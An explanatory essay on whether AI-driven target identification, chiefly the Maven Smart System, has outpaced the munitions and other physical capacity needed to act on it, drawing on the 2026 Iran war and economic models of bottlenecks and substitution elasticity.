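# When AI Perception Outpaces the Physical Capacity to Act on It

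## What does it mean for perception to outpace the capacity to act?

AI systems now find things worth acting on, such as a missile launcher in a satellite image, a candidate drug or a leaking pipe, far faster than people can unaided. Someone still has to fire at the launcher, make and test the drug or dig up the pipe. This takes physical capacity, meaning weapons, machines, laboratories, energy, transport and people. The hypothesis is that AI has sped up perception (collecting and interpreting data to identify something people could act on) and planning (choosing and scheduling a response) so much that physical capacity now limits results.

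The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is the most striking case for the idea that AI perception can outpace the capacity to act. American forces used AI to choose targets at great speed, and within months the United States was short of some of its most advanced missiles. The timing suggests a connection, but the missiles might have run short without AI.

### Five steps from sensing to acting

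Most responses pass through five steps: sense, identify, plan, decide, and act. Perception covers the first two, in which sensors collect data and software or analysts identify something in it. A planner then chooses and schedules a response, someone with authority decides to go ahead, and people or machines act.

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, puts most of this on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how it works. Data arrive from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals. The version that US Central Command ran in the Middle East in 2024 drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes, and a human analyst confirms or rejects each one. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or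 launchers that could hit the target, and the user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds, which brings the process back to sensing. Software does or assists the first four steps, but it does not increase the number of missiles.

Throughput is the number of cases a process completes in a given time. If every case has to go through all five steps, the steady throughput of the whole is that of its slowest step, the bottleneck:

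throughput = min(sense, identify, plan, decide, act)

Here, perception and the capacity to act each mean the number of cases that step can handle in a day. Speeding up any step other than the slowest does not increase the number of cases completed, and speeding up the slowest helps only until another step becomes the slowest.

Maven began as an attempt to relieve a bottleneck at the identify step. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS, American drones recorded more video than the available trained analysts could watch, and nobody ever reviewed some of the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. Buying more drones would only have lengthened the queue of unwatched video. Computer vision helped, which raised the question of which step would become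 the next bottleneck.

The formula simplifies in two ways. It treats the steps as inputs that cannot replace each other, an assumption economists relax with a number called the elasticity of substitution. It also gives every case equal weight. A force that finds 1,000 targets but can strike only 200 may choose the 200 that matter most, and a laboratory can do the same with candidate drugs, so better perception can improve results even when throughput stays the same.

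### How a store hides the limit

A process can run faster than its bottleneck for a while if it has a stock to draw on. A stock is the amount in store now, and a flow is the rate at which people add to it or use it up.

In a hypothetical example, analysts identify 100 cases a day. Suppliers deliver enough material to act on 200 a day, and a full warehouse holds enough for another 3,000. Identification is the bottleneck, so output is 100 cases a day and the warehouse stock goes unused. AI then raises identification to 1,000 cases a day. Planning and approval keep up, but deliveries still cover only 200.

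| Day | Cases found | Covered by new deliveries | Covered from the warehouse | Total acted on | Left in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 800 | 0 |
| 5 onward | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

On day 1, output is ten times what it was before AI, and an observer would conclude that AI had made the whole process ten times faster. From day 5 it is only twice the old level. Output averages 300 cases a day over the first thirty days and about 208 over a year, so the apparent gain depends heavily on when one measures it. By day 30 analysts have found 30,000 cases and 21,000 are still waiting, though many will be out of date, since a launcher can drive away and a leak can get worse.

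Raising identification again, to 2,000 a day, would only empty the warehouse sooner, in under two days, and output would settle at the same 200. Raising deliveries from 200 to 300 would increase steady output by 100. A simple test for a bottleneck is to increase the capacity of one step slightly and see whether steady output changes.

The warehouse would need 15 days to replace the stock it lost in four, even if no cases went out, and 30 days if 100 cases a day were still going out.

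Strike rates in real campaigns also depend on the period measured. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war but averaged about 340 a day over the first 38 days, based on figures from CSIS and the White House. An opening attack goes after the most obvious targets, and fewer of those remain each day, so the decline alone does not show that anything ran out.

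### Four claims in one

"Perception has outpaced the capacity to act" bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. AI has sped up perception and planning. The best evidence would be the same task, timed with and without the software and held to the same standard of accuracy.
2. Physical capacity has grown more slowly. Figures for production, deliveries and staffing over the same years can settle this.
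3. Physical capacity now sets the limit. Signs of it would be emptying stores, known cases that nobody handles for lack of means, and output that rises when someone adds capacity.
4. AI is the reason physical capacity sets the limit. This calls for a comparison with what would have happened without AI.

The list runs roughly from easiest to hardest to prove, and a claim can be true while the next one fails. If delivery capacity in the example had been 5,000 a day all along, AI would have raised identification tenfold with no growth in deliveries, yet there would have been capacity to spare. If analysts had been finding 300 cases a day before AI arrived, deliveries of 200 a day would already have been the bottleneck, and AI would have lengthened an existing queue and drained the warehouse faster.

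That last possibility is plausible for American missiles. According to *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, the Pentagon decided after the Cold War to prioritize the quality of its weapons over their number. That was long before Project Maven started in 2017. The article also limits the shortage to interceptors, which destroy incoming missiles, drones or aircraft, and stand-off weapons, which a force launches from beyond the enemy's reach. Stocks of ordinary shells and bombs remain large. Physical capacity may therefore be the limiting factor for one kind of weapon but far from it for another, a difference that a judgment about munitions in general would miss.

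### Limits that are not physical

Unhandled cases can build up for reasons unrelated to factories. In the earlier example, if the officials who must approve each response could get through only 150 a day, only 150 responses would go out. Unhandled cases would grow by 850 a day, much as before, but the warehouse would stay full because deliveries would exceed use. A full warehouse while cases wait therefore points to a limit in approval, law or politics, whereas an emptying one points to a physical limit.

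The test is less clear-cut in practice because governments seldom let a stockpile run out. A commander who wants to keep 1,000 responses in reserve for another war will stop drawing on the stockpile during day 3. After that, the limit on output is partly the number of weapons and partly a judgement about risk.

Human approval is also easier to speed up than physical capacity. An official who spends ten seconds on a case instead of ten minutes clears sixty times as many, without a new factory but possibly with much worse judgement. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, who fears that approval of targets could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine's output. It also describes the US missile strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 170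 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still did not mark the site, once part of a base, as a school, and that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be at fault and blamed human error. Whatever the cause, a count of targets struck would include the school, which is a reason to be wary of treating throughput as success.

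Legal and administrative rules also delay action, and AI can reduce some of these delays. For instance, American officers must go through a foreign-disclosure review before sharing intelligence with an ally, a process CSIS calls notoriously slow. Maven now has a tool that tracks disclosure requests and draws on a library of disclosure policy run by a language model.

Political limits are the hardest to separate from physical ones. When the United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April 2026, American strikes fell away, although the aircraft could carry as much as before. Reports give two different reasons for President Trump's later restraint. CFR cites reports that a shortage of interceptors persuaded him to call off a major attack on Iran. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, Reuters, 2026) reports that by November he was holding off because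 he thought more bombing would not change the outcome and might lead Iran to retaliate against energy facilities in the Gulf. These may well be separate decisions, one physical and one political, but they may also overlap, since a government with few interceptors left has more to fear from retaliation.

### The wars of 2022 to 2026

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the war is now in its fifth year. Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that they agreed on a large prisoner exchange but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or long-term security guarantees. Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026) reported that Davyd Arakhamia, a member of the Ukrainian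 delegation, still thought a settlement was possible before the new year. On 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round in 2026.

The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters attacked Israel and Israel responded with an air and ground campaign. The two sides reached a ceasefire agreement in October 2025. More than a year later, *Israel agrees to allow international peacekeepers into occupied Gaza* (deHahn, 2026) described its implementation as still delayed or violated. Israel said on 30 November 2026 that it would admit a first group of peacekeepers, and Hamas called for a "genuine ceasefire" in response. Six days later, an Israeli air strike in Gaza City killed Hamas's military chief, Nafiz Sobaih (AP, *Israeli strike kills Hamas' military chief in Gaza*, 2026).

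Israel and the United States fought Iran for twelve days in June 2025 and attacked again the following February. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) and ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) largely agree on what came next, though their dates for the June 2026 memorandum differ by one day.

- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel strike Iran and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fires missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, and soon claims control of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil. Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed group in Lebanon, joins in on 2 March.
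- 7 April: Washington and Tehran announce a two-week ceasefire, which Trump later extends indefinitely. Talks in Pakistan fail a few days afterwards, and the US Navy starts a blockade.
- 17 June: The two governments sign a memorandum that formalises the ceasefire, ends the blockade and allows 60 days for a final agreement.
- 8 July: After new strikes by both sides, Trump declares the ceasefire over.
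- 17 August: The 60 days run out with no agreement, and within days Washington announces heavy new sanctions.

By early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled and the United States was again enforcing a blockade. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, but far less intensely than in the first weeks.

The first weeks of the Iran war bear most directly on stockpiles. The opening campaign lasted less than six weeks, short enough for a force to fight largely with what it already had, and deliveries continued during the pause that followed while use fell. The war in Ukraine has lasted so long that what factories and allies can deliver each month matters far more than the stockpiles held in 2022.

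## How do economists work out which step limits output?

Economists start with how a fall in one good's price affects demand for other goods. It raises demand for complements, which people use together with the good, and lowers demand for substitutes, which can take its place. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) applies this to AI, treating it as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. Prediction here means using information one has to produce information one lacks. That includes labelling an object in an image, so much of what Maven's computer vision does counts as prediction.

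They use photography as a comparison. When semiconductors made arithmetic cheap, cameras began to use arithmetic instead of chemistry. Demand rose for camera hardware and software and fell for film chemicals.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) divide every activity into data, prediction, judgement, action and outcomes. For a patient in pain, the X-ray is data, the diagnosis is a prediction, weighing the treatments is judgement and giving one is action. If diagnosis becomes cheap, doctors catch more conditions early, and patients and doctors have more treatment decisions to make. The article concentrates on judgement, but Bylin's (2022) summary of their later book, *Prediction Machines* (2018), lists data, judgement and action as the complements that gain value as prediction gets cheaper.

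Some kinds of judgement lose value as prediction improves. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a choice between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the safe action always yields 10, while the risky one yields 16 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones, with even odds. The risky action averages 8, so someone with no prediction chooses the safe one. Judgement in the model is the ability to spot something hidden that would raise or lower the good payoff, say by 8. Spotting a hidden benefit raises the risky average to 12, so the person switches to the risky action. Spotting a hidden cost changes nothing, because the person would have chosen the safe action anyway.

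If a reliable prediction shows that conditions are good, the person expects 16 from acting and so acts. Learning of a hidden benefit would not change that choice, but learning of a hidden cost would, because it cuts the payoff to 8, below the safe option's 10. Better prediction therefore raises the value of judgement that stops an action and lowers the value of judgement that prompts one. For example, knowing that a building on an old map is now a school becomes more valuable, because it can stop an action.

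Readers of the 2016 article objected that machines might take over judgement too. In the article's example, engineers made driving manageable by having a machine predict what a human driver would do, and a machine that predicts people's decisions can make those decisions in their place. The objection is weaker for action, because a forecast of what a surgeon would do does not perform the operation, although a good forecast may prevent an unnecessary one.

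A complement can become more valuable without its supply increasing. If a hospital can add operating-room hours, cheap diagnosis leads to more operations. If it cannot, the waiting list grows. To calculate how much output rises in each case, economists need a formula that links inputs to output.

### The production function

The minimum formula for throughput leaves no room for replacing one input with another, but a force with better intelligence may fire one missile where it used to fire two. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function covers the cases between no replacement and perfect replacement. For perception P and physical capacity C, it is

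Y = [a·P^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on perception. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much users change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. At σ = 0.5, if missiles become 10% more expensive relative to intelligence, users cut the ratio of missiles to intelligence by about 5%.

When σ is below one, ρ is negative and output is zero if either input is missing. As σ falls towards zero, the formula approaches min(P, C), the smaller of the two inputs. At σ = 1 it becomes P^a·C^(1 − a), the Cobb-Douglas form. When σ is above one, either input can produce some output on its own.

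In a hypothetical case, perception (P) and physical capacity (C) both start at 100 with equal weights, so output is also 100. Perception then grows while physical capacity stays at 100.

| σ | Output when perception grows tenfold | Output when perception is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 134 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 255 | 800 |
| 1 | 316 | No limit |
| 2 | 433 | No limit |

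At σ = 0.3, a tenfold improvement in perception captures nearly all the possible gain. At σ = 0.75, the gain is still limited, but the limit is so high that it hardly matters for years.

The formula also makes being a bottleneck a matter of degree. In the row for σ = 0.5, 1% more of either input initially raises output by about 0.5%. After perception has grown tenfold, 1% more perception adds only 0.09%, while 1% more physical capacity adds 0.91%. In a competitive market, buyers pay for each input according to what an extra unit of it adds, so these percentages are also the inputs' shares of total cost. Economists can therefore use ordinary accounts to find the main limit. If an input becomes plentiful and its share of spending falls, it is a complement to the others and no longer the main limit, and the scarce input is the one whose share is rising.

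This test works poorly for military budgets because governments buy missiles and software through negotiated contracts, often years ahead. The price of an interceptor in a peacetime contract is a weak guide to what one more would be worth during an attack.

### The gain from making one input unlimited

Suppose AI made one input, U, unlimited while all other inputs, R, stayed the same. Let s be U's share of total cost before the change. The gain in output follows in four steps.

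1. Before the change, Y^ρ = a·U^ρ + (1 − a)·R^ρ. Since cost shares match what each input adds, the share of the rest is 1 − s = (1 − a)·(R/Y)^ρ.
2. With σ below one, ρ is negative, so U^ρ shrinks to zero as U grows without limit. Only the other term remains, and the new output satisfies Y_new^ρ = (1 − a)·R^ρ.
3. Dividing by the old Y^ρ gives (Y_new/Y)^ρ = 1 − s.
4. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ, which equals −σ/(1 − σ), gives

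Y_new/Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. They also consider all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they estimate at a third of GDP.

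| Cost share of the unlimited input | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third (cognitive work) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One half | 35% | 100% | 700% |

When the input makes up half of all costs, output doubles at σ = 0.5 but rises by only 35% at σ = 0.3. The gains are finite because output still depends on the remaining inputs. They are also very sensitive to σ, so an argument about the effects of AI can depend on a parameter little known outside economics.

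If software cost nothing, the people and machines now producing it could do other work, a gain the calculation leaves out. If they were equally useful there, the exponent would become −1/(1 − σ), so unlimited software would add about 4% at σ = 0.5 instead of 2%, and an unlimited input that accounts for half of costs would quadruple output. The size of this extra gain depends on how much time there is to move people and machines to other work. A programmer can retrain in a few years, but freeing intelligence analysts in the middle of a war does not produce more missiles, so for a short campaign the calculation that holds everything else fixed is the better guide.

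### Baumol's cost disease and automation since 1950

The rise in the cost share of physical capacity from 50% to 91% in the σ = 0.5 example is a case of what economists call Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that improve slowly take a growing share of spending if people still want what they produce. William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time. Productivity elsewhere had soared and pulled up musicians' wages, so live music became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones (2026) later made the same point about computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writing that desktop machines have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but their users are not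 100 million times more productive, since someone still has to decide what to compute.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, built a model to measure how much this matters. Output comes from many tasks, and the elasticity between them is 0.3, so every task is essential and the worst-performed ones are weak links. Within a task, though, a machine can fully replace a worker. Firms use the machine when

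ψ_k/r ≥ ψ_ℓ/w

where ψ_k and ψ_ℓ are what a unit of capital and a unit of labour produce on that task, r is the cost of capital and w is the wage. If the switch happens smoothly, it brings no gain on the day it happens, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, since the machine goes on improving faster than the worker would have.

This gives an equation for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain:

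productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's income share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate baseline growth at −0.1% a year or less. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, and capital received 35% of income on average. Multiplying that difference by capital's share and adding baseline growth gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the official statistics.

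They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved at the same pace but taken on no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. With a fixed set of tasks, better machines mainly make those tasks cheaper, and capital's share of income shrinks. By 2023 that share would have been close to zero, compared with an actual 42%, so further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to productivity. In reality machines did take on new tasks, and they estimate that the automated share of tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

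The same reasoning applies to processes such as targeting. Speeding up software that already identifies objects in images improves an automated task, so the returns shrink. Automating the next manual step is the kind of change that produced most of the growth in the American data.

The 87% depends on some bold measurement. No official series records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches and summarises sources, to list tasks and estimate how far each was automated at different dates. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss from freezing automation falls to 57%. If σ is 0.5, the loss rises to 134%, which means productivity would have declined. Halving the estimated pace of automation weakens the result more, because the minimum advantage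 of machines over workers drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. Estimates for single industries are lower, from 20% for computers to 57% for motor vehicles, partly because the freeze starts only in 1987 for most of them.

The March 2026 draft is marked as preliminary. Balsinde (2026), summarizing a February presentation of the work in *Past Automation and Future AI*, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The direction of the result looks more certain than its size.

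### Two simulated futures

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that research also uses machines. Better machines lead to more ideas, which improve the machines further and let them take on more tasks. The two economists model this loop at two speeds.

If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If instead machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. An infinite income shows that the equations no longer describe a real economy, but it also means that nothing in the model limits growth any more.

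These numbers have also changed since the March version. In Jones's slides for a talk on 1 May 2026, the slow future reaches 2.6%, up from 2.5%, and the fast one reaches 13%, up from almost 10%.

Whether growth explodes depends on a quantity the authors call Φ, which measures how strongly the loop feeds itself. Their approximation is

Φ ≈ [worker improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / initial growth of output

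The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. When Φ is below one, growth settles at a steady rate, and when it is above one, growth explodes. In the business-sector scenario, worker improvement is 0.5%, the automation rate is 1.7%, σ is 0.3 and initial growth is 3%, which gives a Φ of about 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of 4%, Φ is about 2. Even then, growth in the model takes roughly 40 years to explode, because the remaining human tasks limit output until there are hardly any left.

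In Jones and Tonetti's model, the slow input is human labour. In a missile shortage it could equally be a factory, a rocket motor or a supply of explosive, but they don't treat any of these separately from other capital. Another pair of researchers divides inputs in a way that is closer to the distinction between perception and physical capacity.

### Intelligence that levels off

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into work that people or software can do remotely and work that needs physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. They combine the two kinds of work with a CES function and set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.6. In their simulations, computing power for AI grows very fast while physical capital stays fixed.

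*The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article for a general audience, explains the idea with baseball. A batter's brain predicts the path of the ball and coordinates dozens of muscles. A batter with a far better brain would still miss some balls, because some are out of reach and others move too fast.

In the paper's baseline case, AI already does all the remote work and all people work in the physical sector. The first doubling of AI capital then raises output by 37%, the second by 28% and the tenth by about 1%. If AI capital doubled every six months, the fastest pace Kording and Marinescu simulate, ten doublings would take five years. However much AI capital was added, output could never exceed 3.2 times its starting level. That figure is illustrative, because they chose some of the weights behind it to produce a clear pattern in wages and did not estimate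 them from data. A ceiling exists whatever the weights, provided σ is below one and the physical sector does not grow.

The physical sector also grows, but more slowly. American capital input rose 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, by one estimate, while the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. At those rates, the ceiling on output would rise by a few percent a year, and output would eventually grow at about the same rate.

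The economists are mainly interested in wages. As AI takes over remote work, people move into physical jobs. Their wages rise at first because cheap AI makes physical work more productive. Under the baseline assumptions, wages later fall as more workers share the same equipment. Making it easier to substitute remote and physical work for each other increases output but tends to lower wages near full automation.

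### Evidence on the elasticity

Most of the evidence on σ concerns substitution between capital and labour. According to Jones and Tonetti, Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies supports an average of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, and Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti argue for a value of 0.3 between tasks on the grounds that this elasticity should be lower than these figures, because firms can replace labour with capital partly by changing which tasks machines do.

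The share of income going to computers provides a separate check. Computers became much cheaper and more numerous after 2000, but their share of US business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers substituted easily for other inputs (σ above one), firms would have spent a larger share on them as prices fell. The falling share is consistent with computers and other inputs being complements (σ below one).

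Studies of materials and parts disagree more. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) collects estimates of how easily firms replace one purchased input with another. Atalay uses changes in US military purchases to isolate price movements and puts the elasticity below 0.2, close to the minimum formula. Carvalho and colleagues traced the effects of an earthquake through Japanese supply chains. They estimate 1.2 between the inputs a firm buys from different suppliers and 0.6 between purchased inputs as a whole and the firm's own labour and capital. Carvalho's two estimates can both be true because a car maker can often get a similar part from another supplier, but extra workers on the assembly line will not make up for having no parts.

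*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers, and the result depends on how compute is measured. Using total compute gives σ = 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Adjusting for the growing size of frontier experiments gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make them almost perfect complements. Both estimates use the same 27 yearly observations of companies, too few to settle which is right.

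There is no direct estimate of σ between intelligence and physical work, the split that Kording and Marinescu care about. They borrowed a σ of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one. The match is loose, since much manufacturing labour is physical. Kording writes in the blog post *Intelligence saturation* that the right number can be measured and should be. None of these studies covers military operations, so anyone who applies their σ values to targets and missiles is guessing.

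### The dispute over weak links

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but doubts that its parameters will still hold as AI advances. In their model, one common stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, so firms cannot aim research at their bottlenecks. Real firms have a strong incentive to do this, because removing a bottleneck pays better than improving anything else. Coey adds that people often do a task together with AI, which could speed up the tasks the model leaves to slow-improving workers. He suggests adding digital workers as a third input that companies can increase by investing.

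These are fair criticisms of the model's structure, and Coey concedes that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build. How much directed research helps depends on the bottleneck. Funding can help find a new supplier or a better design, but it can do less about a rule that a trial must follow patients for two years.

The blogger Bayesian Investor attributes the disagreement to speed. He expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He objects that the data series Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of general-purpose AI. He also says the slow growth Jones projects comes almost entirely from the low elasticity rather than the automation rate.

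The approximation for Φ suggests that the low elasticity σ matters, but that the speed of automation matters more over the range of values people argue about. With the other business-sector numbers unchanged, increasing σ from 0.2 to 0.5 raises Φ from about 0.9 to 1.3. Doubling the automation rate from 1.7% to 3.4% while keeping σ at 0.3 raises Φ to 1.8. This strengthens Bayesian Investor's larger point.

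Bara's small model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is just as sensitive to speed. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, are often hard for machines, while chess and algebra are easy for them. Bara assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing about 22% a year, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every six months instead, the same gap would close in about 13 years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a more elaborate model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

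Jones relies mostly on history to answer those who expect rapid change. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet each automated much work, but average American income has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, with higher pay. Reading scans was only one of their tasks. Past technologies left people plenty of other tasks to move to, though, so the record is a weaker guide to a technology that may learn most of them. Jones does not rule out an explosion, and thinks the likely path lies somewhere between the two simulated futures.

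The two sides come closest to agreeing on what happens once machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti show that if machines become unlimited at 95% of tasks while people must do the other 5%, output grows by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the simulations. If machines can do the last 5% as well, they can produce more machines without waiting for anyone, and this limit disappears. Almost all of the long-run difference therefore comes from a small group of tasks that nobody can identify in advance. Jones and Tonetti also simulate one version in which 3% of tasks always need people and another in which none do. In the business-sector scenario, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so economists might not be able to tell from decades of growth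 statistics which one the economy was on.

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is true of the elasticity between machines and people. But he also expects weak links, such as energy, to keep limiting growth after 2030. It would then matter how easily an economy full of machines could make do with less energy per unit of output, which would be measured by another σ, for a different pair of inputs.

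## How much faster has AI made finding and planning targets?

Most published evidence on how much AI has sped up perception and planning in war concerns the Maven Smart System. It may save the most time by combining data from many sources. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analysing it.

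If Cukor's split is right, software that did all the collecting would let an analyst handle 33 times as many cases. Making collecting ten times faster would let the analyst handle only about eight times as many, because analysis would then take up nearly a quarter of the time. Planning involved similarly tedious work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

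Maven has also included a large language model since late 2024, at first Anthropic's Claude. Commanders can ask for a list of a certain kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, Klare writes, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

### What the figures count

The best-known figures for Maven measure different things.

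| Published figure | What it counts | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matching more than 2,000 | Staff needed for similar targeting performance | Army exercises, compared with the 2003 Iraq war |
| Under 100 a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | Targets processed | An official's estimate |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | First day of the Iran war |
| 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Weapons used and targets struck | First four days |
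| Over 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | Whole opening campaign |

The staffing figure comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces the corps's use of Maven from a first experiment in August 2020, which did not go especially well, to 2022, by which time the system was central to its targeting. A 2024 analysis by Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that a cell of about 20 people could match the output of the Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. An exercise can show that a small cell keeps up the pace, but it is a poor guide to how often the cell would choose the wrong target in a real war.

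Computer vision raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000, according to an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models. Steckler (2026) reports these figures in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, and they come from a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. It isn't clear whether staff actually reached 5,000 targets in a day or only had the capacity to, or how much checking each target received.

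Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a much larger claim in a television clip replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas for Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, these figures make each planner 1,300 to 2,600 times as productive and leave about five minutes per target, even if the planner worked twelve hours every day. Sankar's company sells the software, and he did not explain which parts of the work he was comparing.

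These estimates range from tenfold to more than a thousandfold, and nobody has published a timed test of the same task with and without Maven at the same accuracy. Still, there is little doubt that AI has made the work faster. Even the lowest estimate is a large gain, and officers with no stake in Palantir describe the old shortage of analysts in much the same way. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts to process it.

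### How much credit AI deserves for the strikes on Iran

CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no figure for the earlier period. Manson is more careful, telling Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Sankar's comparison supports her, since he says the United States prepared about 1,000 targets in 2003 without Maven.

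Planners can build up a target list over weeks, and a force with enough aircraft and missiles within range can strike the targets on it in a day. The first-day total therefore reflects preparation and firepower as much as the speed of finding targets. If Sankar is even roughly right, AI mainly shortened the preparation.

The figure for the first 96 hours comes from a sworn declaration by Stanley that the Justice Department filed on 15 June 2026 in an environmental lawsuit. The civil rights organisation NAACP had sued over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power data centres for Elon Musk's AI company xAI. According to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the government used the declaration to help argue for dismissing the case. Stanley praised the "operational efficiency" that xAI's Grok model had made possible and warned that closing the plant would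 hold back later versions.

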